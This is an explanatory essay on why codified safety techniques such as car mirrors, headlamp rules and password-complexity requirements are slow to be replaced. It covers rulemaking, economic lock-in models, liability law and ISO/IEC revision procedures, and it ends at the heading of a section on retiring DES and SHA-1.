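# How hard it is to replace a safety technique once it is written into standards or law

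## What it means to write a safety technique into a rule

In the United States, every new passenger car must have a flat mirror on the driver's side. *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of its regulations), reads: "Each passenger car shall have an outside mirror of unit magnification." Unit magnification means a car behind looks the same size in the mirror as it would to the naked eye. A camera on the door and a screen inside can do a similar job, and in 2014 Tesla and an association of carmakers petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to accept cameras instead. Five years later, in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 111, Rear Visibility* (2019), NHTSA asked the public for more evidence. In 2025 it was still collecting data on how drivers use mirrors and cameras.

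The mirror is a safeguard: a specific technique, device or test meant to prevent or limit harm. It is a codified safeguard because the rule names it. When a standard or law already names an older safeguard, how long does a better one take to replace it, and why? Lock-in occurs when the older safeguard stays in use, although a better one exists, because change is costly or forbidden. In other cases, replacement is delayed because the newer safeguard has not yet been proven.

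Car makers, medical device makers and cryptographers have decades of experience with the difficulty of replacing a safety technique once it is written into a rule. The problem now matters for artificial intelligence too, because lawmakers have begun to write particular AI safeguards into rules while the techniques are still new. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on what AI can learn from older industries, warned that standards tied to one AI system architecture "may not be useful for long".

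### Who can change the text

A standard is an agreed set of rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and processes that many people use repeatedly. Narayanan and colleagues count more than 24,000 standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone. SAE, a society of automotive engineers, writes many of the standards for vehicles. A voluntary standard is not binding by itself, and its publisher can revise it without asking a government.

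A safety technique is harder to replace once a law cites the standard that contains it. American regulations usually make an outside standard binding through incorporation by reference, which means citing one dated edition of it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) states that "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." For example, the federal rule on vehicle mirrors still uses the October 1984 edition of an SAE standard to measure how much light a mirror reflects. SAE can publish a new edition, but that doesn't change the legal requirement.

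A regulation that cites a technical standard can turn the standard's advice into a requirement, as the US headlamp rule does. Under the eCFR's *Standard No. 108; Lamps, reflective devices, and associated equipment*, manufacturers must treat the words "should be" and "it is recommended that" in any cited SAE publication as mandatory. When NHTSA rewrote the rule in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2007), the existing version cited about 35 SAE documents in nearly 100 places. SAE had already replaced many of them, and some firms apparently mistook the newest editions for the law. NHTSA copied most of the cited requirements into the rule itself. This made them easier to find but did not update them, because the agency deliberately made no substantive changes.

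A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency issues under authority from the legislature. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which include Standards 108 and 111, are regulations despite their name. Only the agency can amend them, normally by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule. The agency uses this process even for updates that match industry practice. In March 2026, for example, NHTSA published a proposal that would, among other things, bring two windshield standards into line with current industry standards.

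In slow cases, rulemaking can take more than a decade. Speakers at the workshop that Narayanan and colleagues describe said rulemaking at the US workplace safety regulator has seven stages and can take as long as 10 to 12 years. NHTSA first asked what safety rules electric vehicles might need in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022).

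A statute is an act of the legislature, and only the legislature can amend it. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* counts statutes, agency rules and legal principles from court decisions as "regulation", since all three are binding. It helps to separate them when considering delay, because different people write and amend them.

Statutes also limit what an agency can do for a new technique. NHTSA has explained in a letter that it has no authority to approve vehicles or equipment. Each manufacturer certifies its own products against the written standards. A carmaker that wants to replace a mirror with a camera therefore cannot get NHTSA's approval by showing that the camera works as well. It needs an exemption or a change to the standard.

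In Europe, most technical standards for vehicles come through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and EU law gives them legal force (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017, *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*). For many other products, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law.

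### Five levels at which a rule can fix something

The National Academies classify rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The four resulting types set a goal, require a measured performance, require a management process, or name a technique. The test method should be a fifth category, because a test can exclude a technique that the rest of the rule would allow.

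The *goal* in Standard 108 is to reduce accidents, deaths and injuries, partly by "providing adequate illumination of the roadway". Any lamp that lights the road well serves this goal, including lamps nobody has yet invented. But a manufacturer and an inspector could disagree about what counts as adequate.

Rules based on *measured performance* settle such disagreements with numbers. Standard 108's tables of photometric requirements set how much light a beam may or must send in particular directions. This kind of rule is called a performance rule because it sets a result without specifying the technique.

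Standard 108 has no requirement at the level of *management process*. A rule at that level, called a management-based rule, would require a manufacturer to study how its lamps contribute to crashes at night, choose controls, write them into a plan and review the plan at intervals. The manufacturer could choose its own lamps but could not replace the required planning with another activity.

A prescriptive rule requires a *named technique*. The first version of Standard 108, issued in the late 1960s, limited headlighting systems to two 7-inch or four 5¾-inch round sealed beams, which combine lens, reflector and light source in a single unit (NHTSA, 2007). Rectangular units, replaceable bulbs and other designs were each allowed through an amendment, most recently adaptive headlamps in 2022. *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards* (Bomey, 2026) reports that NHTSA has promised a further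 revision, as drivers complain about glare from powerful LEDs.

The *test method* specifies how a laboratory takes its measurements. For headlamps, this includes the test voltage, the axis of measurement and "seasoning", which means running the filament at its design voltage for one percent of its design life.

Seasoning makes sense for an incandescent bulb, but an LED has no filament in the ordinary sense of the word. The current text of Standard 108 keeps the old test vocabulary and fits newer lamps into it by defining "filament" broadly enough to include excited gas and any other part of a light source that generates radiant energy.

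Other tests are harder to adapt to new designs. Standard 126 covers electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control of a skidding car. The government says this standard "assumes the presence of a human driver using a steering wheel", according to *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. A driverless car without a steering wheel might hold the road well and still be impossible to test this way. A performance rule can therefore lock in a technique even when the required result doesn't favor any design, because the test procedure is written for a particular one.

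A regulator can change the technique a rule requires while keeping the safety result it requires, as NHTSA did with brakes. The US standard for light-vehicle brakes contains the words "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", which Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes as an obstacle for cars with no pedals. When NHTSA updated the pedal requirements, it kept the same stopping distances for automated vehicles and provided alternative tests.

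Most rules mix levels, and a manufacturer may sell only what the strictest level allows. The mirror rule has a goal, a measured field of view and a named technique. Someone once asked NHTSA whether the rule would allow a curved mirror on the driver's side if it met the requirements for field of view, mounting and construction. NHTSA said no, because the plain language of the rule specifies a flat mirror.

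### Minimum, accepted route or barrier

When a rule requires a safety technique, its legal effect on a new technique depends on the rule's wording and on what the new technique is meant to do. The rule can set a minimum that allows additions, treat the existing technique as one of several accepted options, or make a better technique unlawful, and rear-view cameras have faced all three situations.

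In the United States, carmakers can add a camera but must keep the mirror. Since 2013, Honda has offered a camera in the passenger-side mirror that shows the area to the right of the car on the center screen when the driver signals a right turn. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that blind-spot alerts and lane-keeping assistance, which also replace no older equipment, have become popular in new cars.

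A rule that sets a minimum does little harm to a new technique that keeps its benefits when used alongside the old device. This is less true of camera mirrors. The manufacturers who petitioned NHTSA gave better fuel economy as the main benefit, and much of that comes from removing the large mirrors. Velvac, a truck mirror maker with a stake in the outcome, suggested in 2017 that NHTSA require both devices, and argued that a camera paired with a more aerodynamic mirror could still save fuel.

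UN Regulation 46, which most European countries use to approve rear-view devices, required mirrors until 2016. Since then, manufacturers have been allowed to install cameras instead, provided they pass tests taken largely from an ISO standard. The regulation is now far more open than the American text, though a third technique would still need its own amendment.

Standard 111 prevents US carmakers from removing the mirror. The same wording allows the camera Honda added but prohibits the replacement Tesla proposed.

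A reform can also leave some barriers in place. The United States allowed headlamps with replaceable bulbs in 1983, according to Jalopnik's *Why Did Automakers Switch From Sealed Beam Headlights?*. But when someone asked late that year about using such lamps in cars with four headlamps, NHTSA answered that the rule prohibited them until it was amended again.

Exemptions make it easier to replace a required technique, but the requirement remains. By 2019, the federal regulator of trucking companies had granted an exemption for camera mirrors on commercial trucks. The general question was still open in 2026, when the agency was asking for comments on whether fleets may use cameras instead of mirrors (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA seeks input on using cameras in place of truck mirrors*).

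### Measuring the wait

Replacement lag is the time between the first good evidence that a better safeguard exists and the point when that safeguard is legal and in ordinary use. Camera mirrors roughly illustrate its four parts. The dates below come from the 2019 Federal Register notice unless the table gives another source.

| Part of the lag | Ends when | Countries applying UN Regulation 46 | United States |
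|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The rule-maker accepts the safety case | By 2016 | NHTSA still collecting data in 2025 |
| Revising the standard | A standards body publishes a text that covers the new technique | ISO 16505, in 2015 | Petitioners urged NHTSA to use the same ISO standard |
| Changing the law | A manufacturer may lawfully use the technique | 2016 | Petitions in 2014 and 2015; mirrors still mandatory in the June 2026 eCFR text |
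| Changing products | The technique is in ordinary use | Not by October 2019 | Cameras only as an addition to mirrors |

The parts can overlap, so the total lag is the time from the first date to the last, not the sum of the rows. Some safeguards skip a part. For example, a regulator can write its own test without waiting for a standards body.

Changing the law does not by itself replace a safety technique. By October 2019, three years after the UN amendment, NHTSA knew of only two car models that had gone on sale with cameras in place of mirrors. One was a Volkswagen with a production run of 250, approved before the amendment, and the other was a Lexus sold only in Japan. An Audi was due to follow. Cost, customer taste and design cycles probably explain more of the delay than the law does, since the law had already changed.

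The start of the replacement lag is the hardest date to determine. NHTSA wrote in 2019 that research between 2006 and 2017 had consistently found safety-relevant faults in prototype and preproduction camera systems, including blooming, in which a following car's headlights spill light across the screen at night. Neither petition supplied objective data on the net effect on safety. NHTSA had asked the carmakers' association and Tesla for more information in 2016 and was still waiting for a response. It is doubtful that the twelve years since the first petition count as replacement lag, because NHTSA did not have good evidence that the camera was the better safeguard.

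According to Jalopnik, composite headlamps, which have a separate bulb, were in use in Europe by the 1950s, about three decades before the United States allowed them. Most of the advantages it describes are in styling and aerodynamics. The long delay shows that a rule kept the design out, but here too, it would take separate evidence to show that the rule made anyone less safe.

The later cases, from encryption to medical alarms, have the same four parts. The count starts when good evidence about safety appears, even if a manufacturer's petition or a first sale abroad came earlier.

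## Why firms keep the established safeguard

Firms often keep an established safeguard after the law allows them to drop it, as most carmakers did with mirrors under UN Regulation 46. Some have good reasons, such as cost or doubts about the new device. Others would gain from switching only if their competitors, suppliers and customers switched too.

### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns when each new user makes it more valuable to the next one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side gets ahead by chance, others join it until everyone drives there. The winning side need not be the better one, and individual drivers would not switch sides for a small reward.

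A technology can also improve with use, even if its users don't need compatible versions. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in flight. A safeguard with many years of use has a similar advantage, because its makers have had time to find and correct its faults.

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in an unknown order, and each chooses technology A or B on arrival. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable with every purchase of it. Suppose a buyer who prefers B would get 10 from B and 6 from A if nobody had bought either, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A leads by more than 40 purchases, this buyer chooses A too, and so does everyone after that. The order in which buyers happen to arrive decides which technology gets that far ahead.

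Arthur developed the argument further in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The table below shows the value of each technology to the next adopter. It is part of a table from that article, which the economists Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce in *Path Dependence* (1998).

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
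| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 4. Each later adopter has even more reason to choose A. After 100 adoptions, the next adopter gets 20 from A, although B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it. The better technique can therefore lose without anyone making a mistake. An established safeguard is like A at the right-hand end of the table, and a new one is like B at the left-hand end.

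### Waiting for the other firm

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that firms with the same preferences will move to a better standard if they fully know one another's preferences. When firms are unsure of one another's preferences, they may all stay with the old standard even though all of them would gain from the new one. They called this excess inertia.

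Suppose two manufacturers, Firm 1 and Firm 2, use the same old safeguard and rely on the same technicians to service it. Both are considering switching to a better one. Each cell of the table shows Firm 1's profit, followed by Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 keeps the old safeguard | Firm 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps the old safeguard | 10, 10 | 7, 6 |
| Firm 1 switches | 6, 7 | 14, 14 |

If both firms use the old safeguard, neither wants to switch alone, because its profit would fall from 10 to 6. If both have switched, neither wants to go back alone, because its profit would fall from 14 to 7. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although both firms prefer the second.

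The problem disappears if the firms can move one after the other and know each other's profits. Once Firm 1 switches, Firm 2 earns 14 by following and only 7 by staying, so it follows. Firm 1 can predict this, so it switches first.

But Firm 1 may not know Firm 2's profits. Firm 2 might have just bought machinery for making the old safeguard. By going first, Firm 1 gains 4 if Firm 2 follows and loses 4 if Firm 2 doesn't, so going first makes sense only if Firm 2 is more likely than not to follow. Waiting looks safer, since Firm 1 can still follow if Firm 2 moves first. Firm 2 reasons the same way, so neither moves.

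Switching to a new safeguard is riskier when its benefit depends on more firms following. Suppose the safeguard benefits a firm only if ten others also adopt it, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten adopt it is only about 35 percent.

A regulator can end the wait by setting a date on which both firms must switch. Neither then risks switching alone, and each earns 14. A new edition of a standard can have a similar effect without legal force if firms trust one another to follow it, but the standards committee may take years to agree on it.

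A mandated switching date helps only if the regulator chooses the right technique. If the new safeguard turns out to be worth 8 to each firm when both use it, the mandate leaves each of them 2 worse off. A rule that names the old safeguard keeps both firms at 10, because neither may lawfully switch.

Products already in use, which economists call the installed base, make it harder to be the first to switch. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines markets that can move to a new standard only gradually, where early adopters bear most of the temporary burden of being incompatible with everyone else. For example, a factory that buys the first machine with a new kind of emergency stop has to train its staff on two systems, while one that buys ten years later may need to teach only the new system.

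An industry can also change too quickly. New buyers may choose the new standard without considering owners of older equipment, who may then find it harder to get parts and service. Farrell and Saloner called this excess momentum. They also found that announcing a product in advance can be critical to an innovation's success. Publishing the date of a new legal requirement probably has a similar effect, because firms can plan their next designs around it.

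### How often lock-in does harm

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices affect which technologies people use today, but they doubt that markets often get stuck with bad ones. A lasting choice may have been a good one, or it may have turned out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody knew at the time. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people failed to take a better option that was known and feasible.

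They argue that someone can usually profit by preventing the bad outcome in Arthur's table. If B's owner expects a hundred adopters, it can sell cheaply to the first few and recover the loss later. Buyers can also look ahead, as people did when they bought early CD players.

However, Arthur found that rational expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse. In the two-firm example, a firm that expects the other to stay is right to stay too. Liebowitz and Margolis show that everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B can both be stable outcomes.

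The historical evidence is a more serious challenge to the idea of harmful lock-in. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survives although typists would do much better with the Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the claims for Dvorak to its inventor, August Dvorak, who also supervised the Navy study often cited in its favor. Several other studies found little or no advantage.

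Home video is another common example. Sony's Betamax reached the United States about two years before VHS, but VHS was outselling it within months of launching there. VHS offered longer recording times at almost the same price, so buyers arguably moved to the better product. Other economists dispute this account of both histories.

Answering Liebowitz and Margolis in a safety case would require evidence from the time of the delay. Independent tests would have to show that the new safeguard prevented more harm than the old one, and this evidence was missing for camera mirrors. The gain would also have to exceed the cost of switching, including retraining and new certification. It would also help to find firms that wanted to switch and did so quickly once a rule or agreement let them move together.

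Liebowitz and Margolis make their argument mainly about markets. They are less confident that people can escape bad choices "where law evolves from law", because nobody can profit from selling a better statute as a firm can from selling a better product. But they cite one reassuring study of American state laws on limited liability companies, in which Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein found that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

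Fifty states can try different texts and copy the best, but a carmaker faces a single federal mirror rule. Carmakers can't lawfully replace the mirror with a camera system, however large a discount its maker offers. The market remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are therefore least useful when a rule names the safeguard.

### Tests, inspectors and patents

Changing a safeguard often means changing the system that checks it. Laboratories already have the equipment and certification to test an established safeguard, and inspectors know what to look for. Each additional product that uses the same test lowers the average cost of testing, which is another form of increasing returns. The first firm to use a different technique may have to help develop a new test and persuade a laboratory to offer it. Its competitors can then use the test for much less, so a firm may reasonably prefer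 to let another firm go first.

Until a new test exists, a new safety technique may have to pass one designed for the old technique. Driverless cars, for example, must pass the American stability control test. A new device can fail such a test for reasons unrelated to safety, or pass it without credit for its main advantage. Makers of medical devices face a related difficulty when they must compare a new device with an older one.

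Patents can help or hinder the replacement of a safeguard. Arthur's model leaves them out by assuming that anyone may use either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the owner of a patented new technique has a reason to subsidize its first users. But a company that earns royalties on the established safeguard has a reason to oppose a new standard.

Patent licenses can also tie firms to the existing standard. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) notes that some standards organizations and patent pools, which license patents in bundles, may offer licenses only to members who agree to follow their standards. A firm that adopts a different safeguard could then lose access to patents it needs for the rest of its product.

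### What happens in court

A person injured by a product in the United States can sue under tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Compliance with a safety standard is usually evidence that the manufacturer took due care, but it is seldom a full defense. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions about technology and found that compliance was almost never conclusive and that failure to comply rarely decided a case by itself. Their sample is fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, but older case law supports the main finding.

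The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without radio receivers had missed storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent, although carrying a radio was not yet the custom in the industry. Hand wrote that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

Courts still treat standards as evidence that a jury can weigh against all the other evidence. In a 2025 case about a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge let Tesla use an SAE standard, which classifies levels of driving automation, to argue that its system required constant supervision by the driver. The jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be cautious about AI standards too, because organizations are writing them before there is much experience of accidents.

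Breaking a binding rule carries more legal risk than departing from a voluntary standard. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can treat the violation itself as a failure to take due care if lawmakers intended the rule to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Following the rule does not give a firm equally strong protection against a negligence claim.

Liability law favors the codified safeguard. If a firm replaces it with something better and an accident follows, the injured person can show that the firm broke a rule, whereas if the firm had kept it, the injured person would have to show that a careful manufacturer would have done more.

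Federal law sometimes bars lawsuits against firms for not adopting a newer safeguard, which lawyers call preemption. After manufacturers introduced airbags in the 1980s, people injured in cars without them sued. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal regulations on airbags and similar restraints preempted these claims. Hurwitz and Lu emphasize that preemption is the exception. Where it applies, firms that keep the older technique face less risk of liability.

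A firm may also worry that a better safeguard will make its older products look defective. Brundage (2020), in *Nobody Used This Design Back Then*, calls this the "iron law of safety innovation": when a firm introduces a feature that saves lives, people sue it for not introducing it earlier. Such cases often reach trial years later, when the feature has become cheap and common.

*Kim v. Toyota*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2018, shows how a company's own improvements can become evidence against it. The driver of a 2005 Toyota pickup lost control, went off an embankment and was severely hurt. He argued that the truck was defective because electronic stability control was not standard equipment. Toyota had offered it as an option, but he had bought the truck without it. His lawyers showed that Toyota had already put the system in some cars in the 1990s and some SUVs in the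 early 2000s.

The jury also heard that no competitor offered stability control on its 2005 pickups, even as an option, and that manufacturers usually introduce expensive new technology as an option first. The jury found for Toyota. The state supreme court held that the trial judge was right to admit evidence of industry practice, but that such evidence cannot settle a case because a whole industry may have been slow to adopt safer designs. A firm's legal risk depends partly on what its competitors do, which gives it another reason to wait for them.

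Brundage, Toyota's lead lawyer on the appeal, wrote the paper for lawyers who defend companies. Its cases show that these lawsuits happen, but not that fear of them has kept a safeguard off the market.

Liability can also push firms toward a new safeguard. In the late 1990s, inventors developed a system that stops a saw blade when it touches flesh. It would have roughly doubled the cost of a tabletop saw, and many manufacturers did not use it. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a $1.5 million judgment over a saw that lacked the system. How liability affects a firm probably depends on whether the firm expects more claims over products it has already sold or over products it would keep selling without the improvement.

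Firms might worry less about liability for their older products if they all switched on the same date. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts consider what people knew when the firm made the product. A firm that switched when its competitors did could show that its earlier products followed the rule and normal practice of their day, although a jury could still find that it should have switched sooner.

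## How standards bodies revise a technique, with evidence from passwords and encryption

A standards committee can give competing firms a common text to switch to, but its members first have to agree on it. In 2026, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic products, first adopted a single procedure for reaching that agreement. Their directives, ISO/IEC (2026), set the voting thresholds and time limits.

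### From the decision to revise to the next review

At ISO and IEC, it is easier to start revising a standard than to start a new one. Their members are national standards bodies, and those that take an active part in a committee are its participating members. A proposal for a new standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four or five of them must also supply experts. A committee can decide to revise a standard at any time, and it needs a two-thirds vote only if the new edition would cover more than the old one.

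| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | How an objector can cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to revise | The committee names a project leader, a working group and target dates | At any time | Argue that no change is needed |
| Working draft | Experts write a text they can agree on | No separate limit | Withhold agreement in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the committee must respond to every comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Raise objections that lead to another draft; two participating members can force a meeting |
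| Enquiry vote | All national bodies vote and may comment | 12 weeks | Vote no, with technical reasons |
| Final vote | National bodies vote on a text that can no longer change technically | 6 weeks | Vote no, with technical reasons |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | 6 weeks | Appeal an earlier decision |
| Review | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws the standard | Within 5 years for a first edition, then up to 12 years after each confirmation | Argue for confirmation |

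The committee draft is probably the easiest stage to prolong because it normally ends by consensus rather than a vote. The directives define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the work. The committee's leaders must hear such opposition and try to resolve it, but they can go ahead if they fail. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the question.

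To pass the enquiry vote and the final vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes each time, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Suppose 24 participating members and six other national bodies vote, and eight participating members vote no while everyone else votes yes. The draft gets exactly two-thirds of the participating members' votes but fails because eight is more than a quarter of 30. The revision can then be sent back for another draft, even though 22 national bodies voted for it.

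A project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless the committee gets one extension of up to a year. The two consultations before that vote take only 20 weeks if each happens once, so most of the three years is left for writing and settling comments. The deadline pushes the committee to finish, but it also helps members who prefer the old text, because the existing edition stays in place if they can prolong the argument until the project is cancelled.

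A committee whose members mostly agree can move much faster. It may skip the committee draft, and a text that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. The enquiry vote, which lasts 12 weeks, is then the only compulsory vote on the text.

Keeping an old technique takes less work than replacing it. An ISO committee can confirm a standard any number of times. A first edition reviewed after five years and then confirmed for another 12 can remain unchanged for 17 years, whereas ISO's previous rules called for a review at least every five years. Members can still propose a revision before the review date, but someone has to justify it.

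ISO and IEC also publish a quicker kind of document, the Publicly Available Specification. It needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and it expires after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A committee can use it to describe a new safeguard quickly, but it may not conflict with an existing international standard, so it cannot overrule one that requires the old safeguard.

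### How long revisions take and how long standards last

The European Commission counts delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to trade within the EU, according to EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. In 2024, harmonised standards took an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal. *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a paper by CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organizations, divides this time into stages. The Commission took 1.7 years to adopt a request, and submission and citation took another 1.2 years. The table shows the years spent drafting in between, alongside the figures for ordinary European standards.

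| Drafting time in 2024 | Written in Europe | Based on ISO or IEC work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Other European standard | 2.6 | 2.7 |

CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference mainly to extra checks, including those by consultants who assess harmonised drafts for the Commission. These checks may well account for much of it, but firms may also have more reason to fight over harmonised standards because they support legislation. The two organizations also have an interest in showing that they did not cause the delay.

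In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that it expects to cut the average time for requesting, drafting and citing a standard from six years to four. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines and make more use of specifications written outside the official bodies. Firms could also use interim documents to support a claim of conformity until the full standard is finished. If drafting still took about three years, one year would remain for the request and the citation, which together took 2.9 years in 2024. The Commission would therefore have to make its own procedures much faster, or the committees would have to draft faster.

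According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the existing regulation has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. The standards meant to support the EU's AI law are among those running late. The proposed reform, which Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to agree on, also aims to bring more small firms, researchers and civil society groups into the committees. *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SBS issued in December with two other business groups, calls for stronger representation of small firms. More participants could bring useful expertise, but they could also prolong the committees' debates.

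How participants affect the speed of standard-setting can be measured at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the IETF's work from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became a business. The IETF publishes some documents as standards and others without endorsement, often using the same committee and publishing process for both. Companies have little reason to fight over unendorsed documents, so Simcoe used them to estimate how long a document would take without conflicting interests.

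Each percentage-point increase in the private-sector share of a committee's participants added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. That share grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard. The effect was larger for standards close to the applications people use, where the technology was changing fastest.

In Simcoe's model, published with the results in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, some of this delay is useful because proposals improve while a committee deliberates, which can produce a better standard. The wait becomes wasteful when the winning firm gains something it cannot easily share, such as a head start in production, because the losing firms then keep bargaining for their own designs after the best proposal is good enough. A committee choosing between two makers' safety devices faces the same conflict,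 but the eight-month figure comes from internet protocols and may not apply to safety devices.

*Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, tracks 3,551 information and communication standards that international bodies issued between 1988 and 2008. By 2010 the bodies had withdrawn 367 of them, or about 10 percent, without a direct successor. The paper calls this a replacement, as distinct from an upgrade, in which a new edition succeeds an old edition of the same standard.

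The economists grouped standards that were about equally likely to contain patented technology, judging by features such as subject and length. If patents made no difference, they would have expected about 42 replacements and 192 upgrades among the standards with patents, but they found 21 replacements and 350 upgrades. In a further analysis that held other features constant, having an essential patent, which anybody using the standard would infringe without a license, reduced the rate of replacement by 60 percent.

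Owners of patents essential to a standard have good reason both to oppose a new standard and to improve the one that earns them royalties. A safeguard can therefore receive regular updates and still be locked in. The measure of replacement is rough, because a body may also withdraw a standard that nobody needs anymore. The published version, *Essential patents and standard dynamics* (2016), found the same pattern and reported that standards changed especially often when a few owners held the patents.

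The lifetimes of standards also differ by field. Blind's earlier study, *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, found that survival depended on the country and on how quickly the technology developed. *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards* (Tamura, 2018) analyzed about 14,000 Japanese industrial standards and found that survival varied by technology and type of standard. A single review interval for all standards will probably be too long for some techniques and needlessly short for others.

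### Passwords

Rules that require a capital letter and a digit in a password come in large part from advice that Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted in 2003. NIST published the advice in 2004 in its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*. It wrote the guideline for federal agencies, but companies and other rule-makers widely copied it.

An appendix estimated the strength of a password in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counted for 4 bits and each of the next seven for 2, so an eight-character password scored 18 bits. A rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters added 6 bits, multiplying the attacker's work by 64. Checking the password against a large dictionary could add another 6.

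The guideline also limited an attacker's chance of guessing a password over its whole life. At one security level, the limit was 1 in 16,384. Regular password changes made the limit easier to meet because they gave an attacker less time to guess each password.

Burr and his co-authors acknowledged that they had little data on the passwords people choose under such rules, and they adapted their estimates from Claude Shannon's work on how predictable English text is. Better data became available when hackers began to publish stolen passwords. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues tested the scoring method on large leaked collections, including 32 million passwords from the company RockYou, and found that it did not reliably predict how well passwords resist guessing. Many people meet the rules in the same way, for example by capitalizing the first letter and putting a digit at the end.

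Also in 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested forced password changes, using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at a university that had required a new one every three months. Many users had made only a small change to the old password. An attacker who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts for 17 percent of the accounts. An attacker who also had a stolen file of scrambled passwords to test guesses against could find the current password for 41 percent of accounts within about three seconds each.

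A better password rule was already available. In a 2011 experiment with about 5,000 participants, Saranga Komanduri and colleagues compared passwords that only had to be at least 16 characters long with passwords that had to be at least eight characters long and meet a full set of composition rules. The longer passwords were harder to guess, and people generally found them less trouble.

NIST issued new editions of its guideline in 2011 and 2013 but kept the old way of estimating password strength. In June 2017, it advised organizations to stop imposing composition rules and regular password changes. It recommended comparing new passwords with lists of common and stolen ones, and requiring a change when there is evidence that someone has obtained the password. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that he regretted much of what he had written.

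NIST's 2017 text said that organizations "should not" use the old rules, which in NIST's vocabulary is a recommendation. The 2025 revision changed this to "shall not", which prohibits the old rules for anyone claiming to follow the guideline. It also set a minimum of 15 characters for a password used without a second form of identification. The new advice came about seven years after the 2010 studies, and the prohibition came another eight years later.

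Other standards changed at different times. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, a widely used international standard for information security, advised organizations to enforce regular password changes. The next edition, in 2022, dropped this advice and warned that frequent changes can lead people to choose unsafe passwords. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, required a change every 90 days until the old version expired in March 2024. The current version keeps the 90-day rule for some accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continuously assesses the risk of each login.

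A company that accepts payment cards could therefore fail an audit for following NIST's new advice from 2017. Several organizations had copied the same safeguard into separate documents, and each document needed its own revision, even though no statute prevented the change.

### Retiring DES and SHA-1

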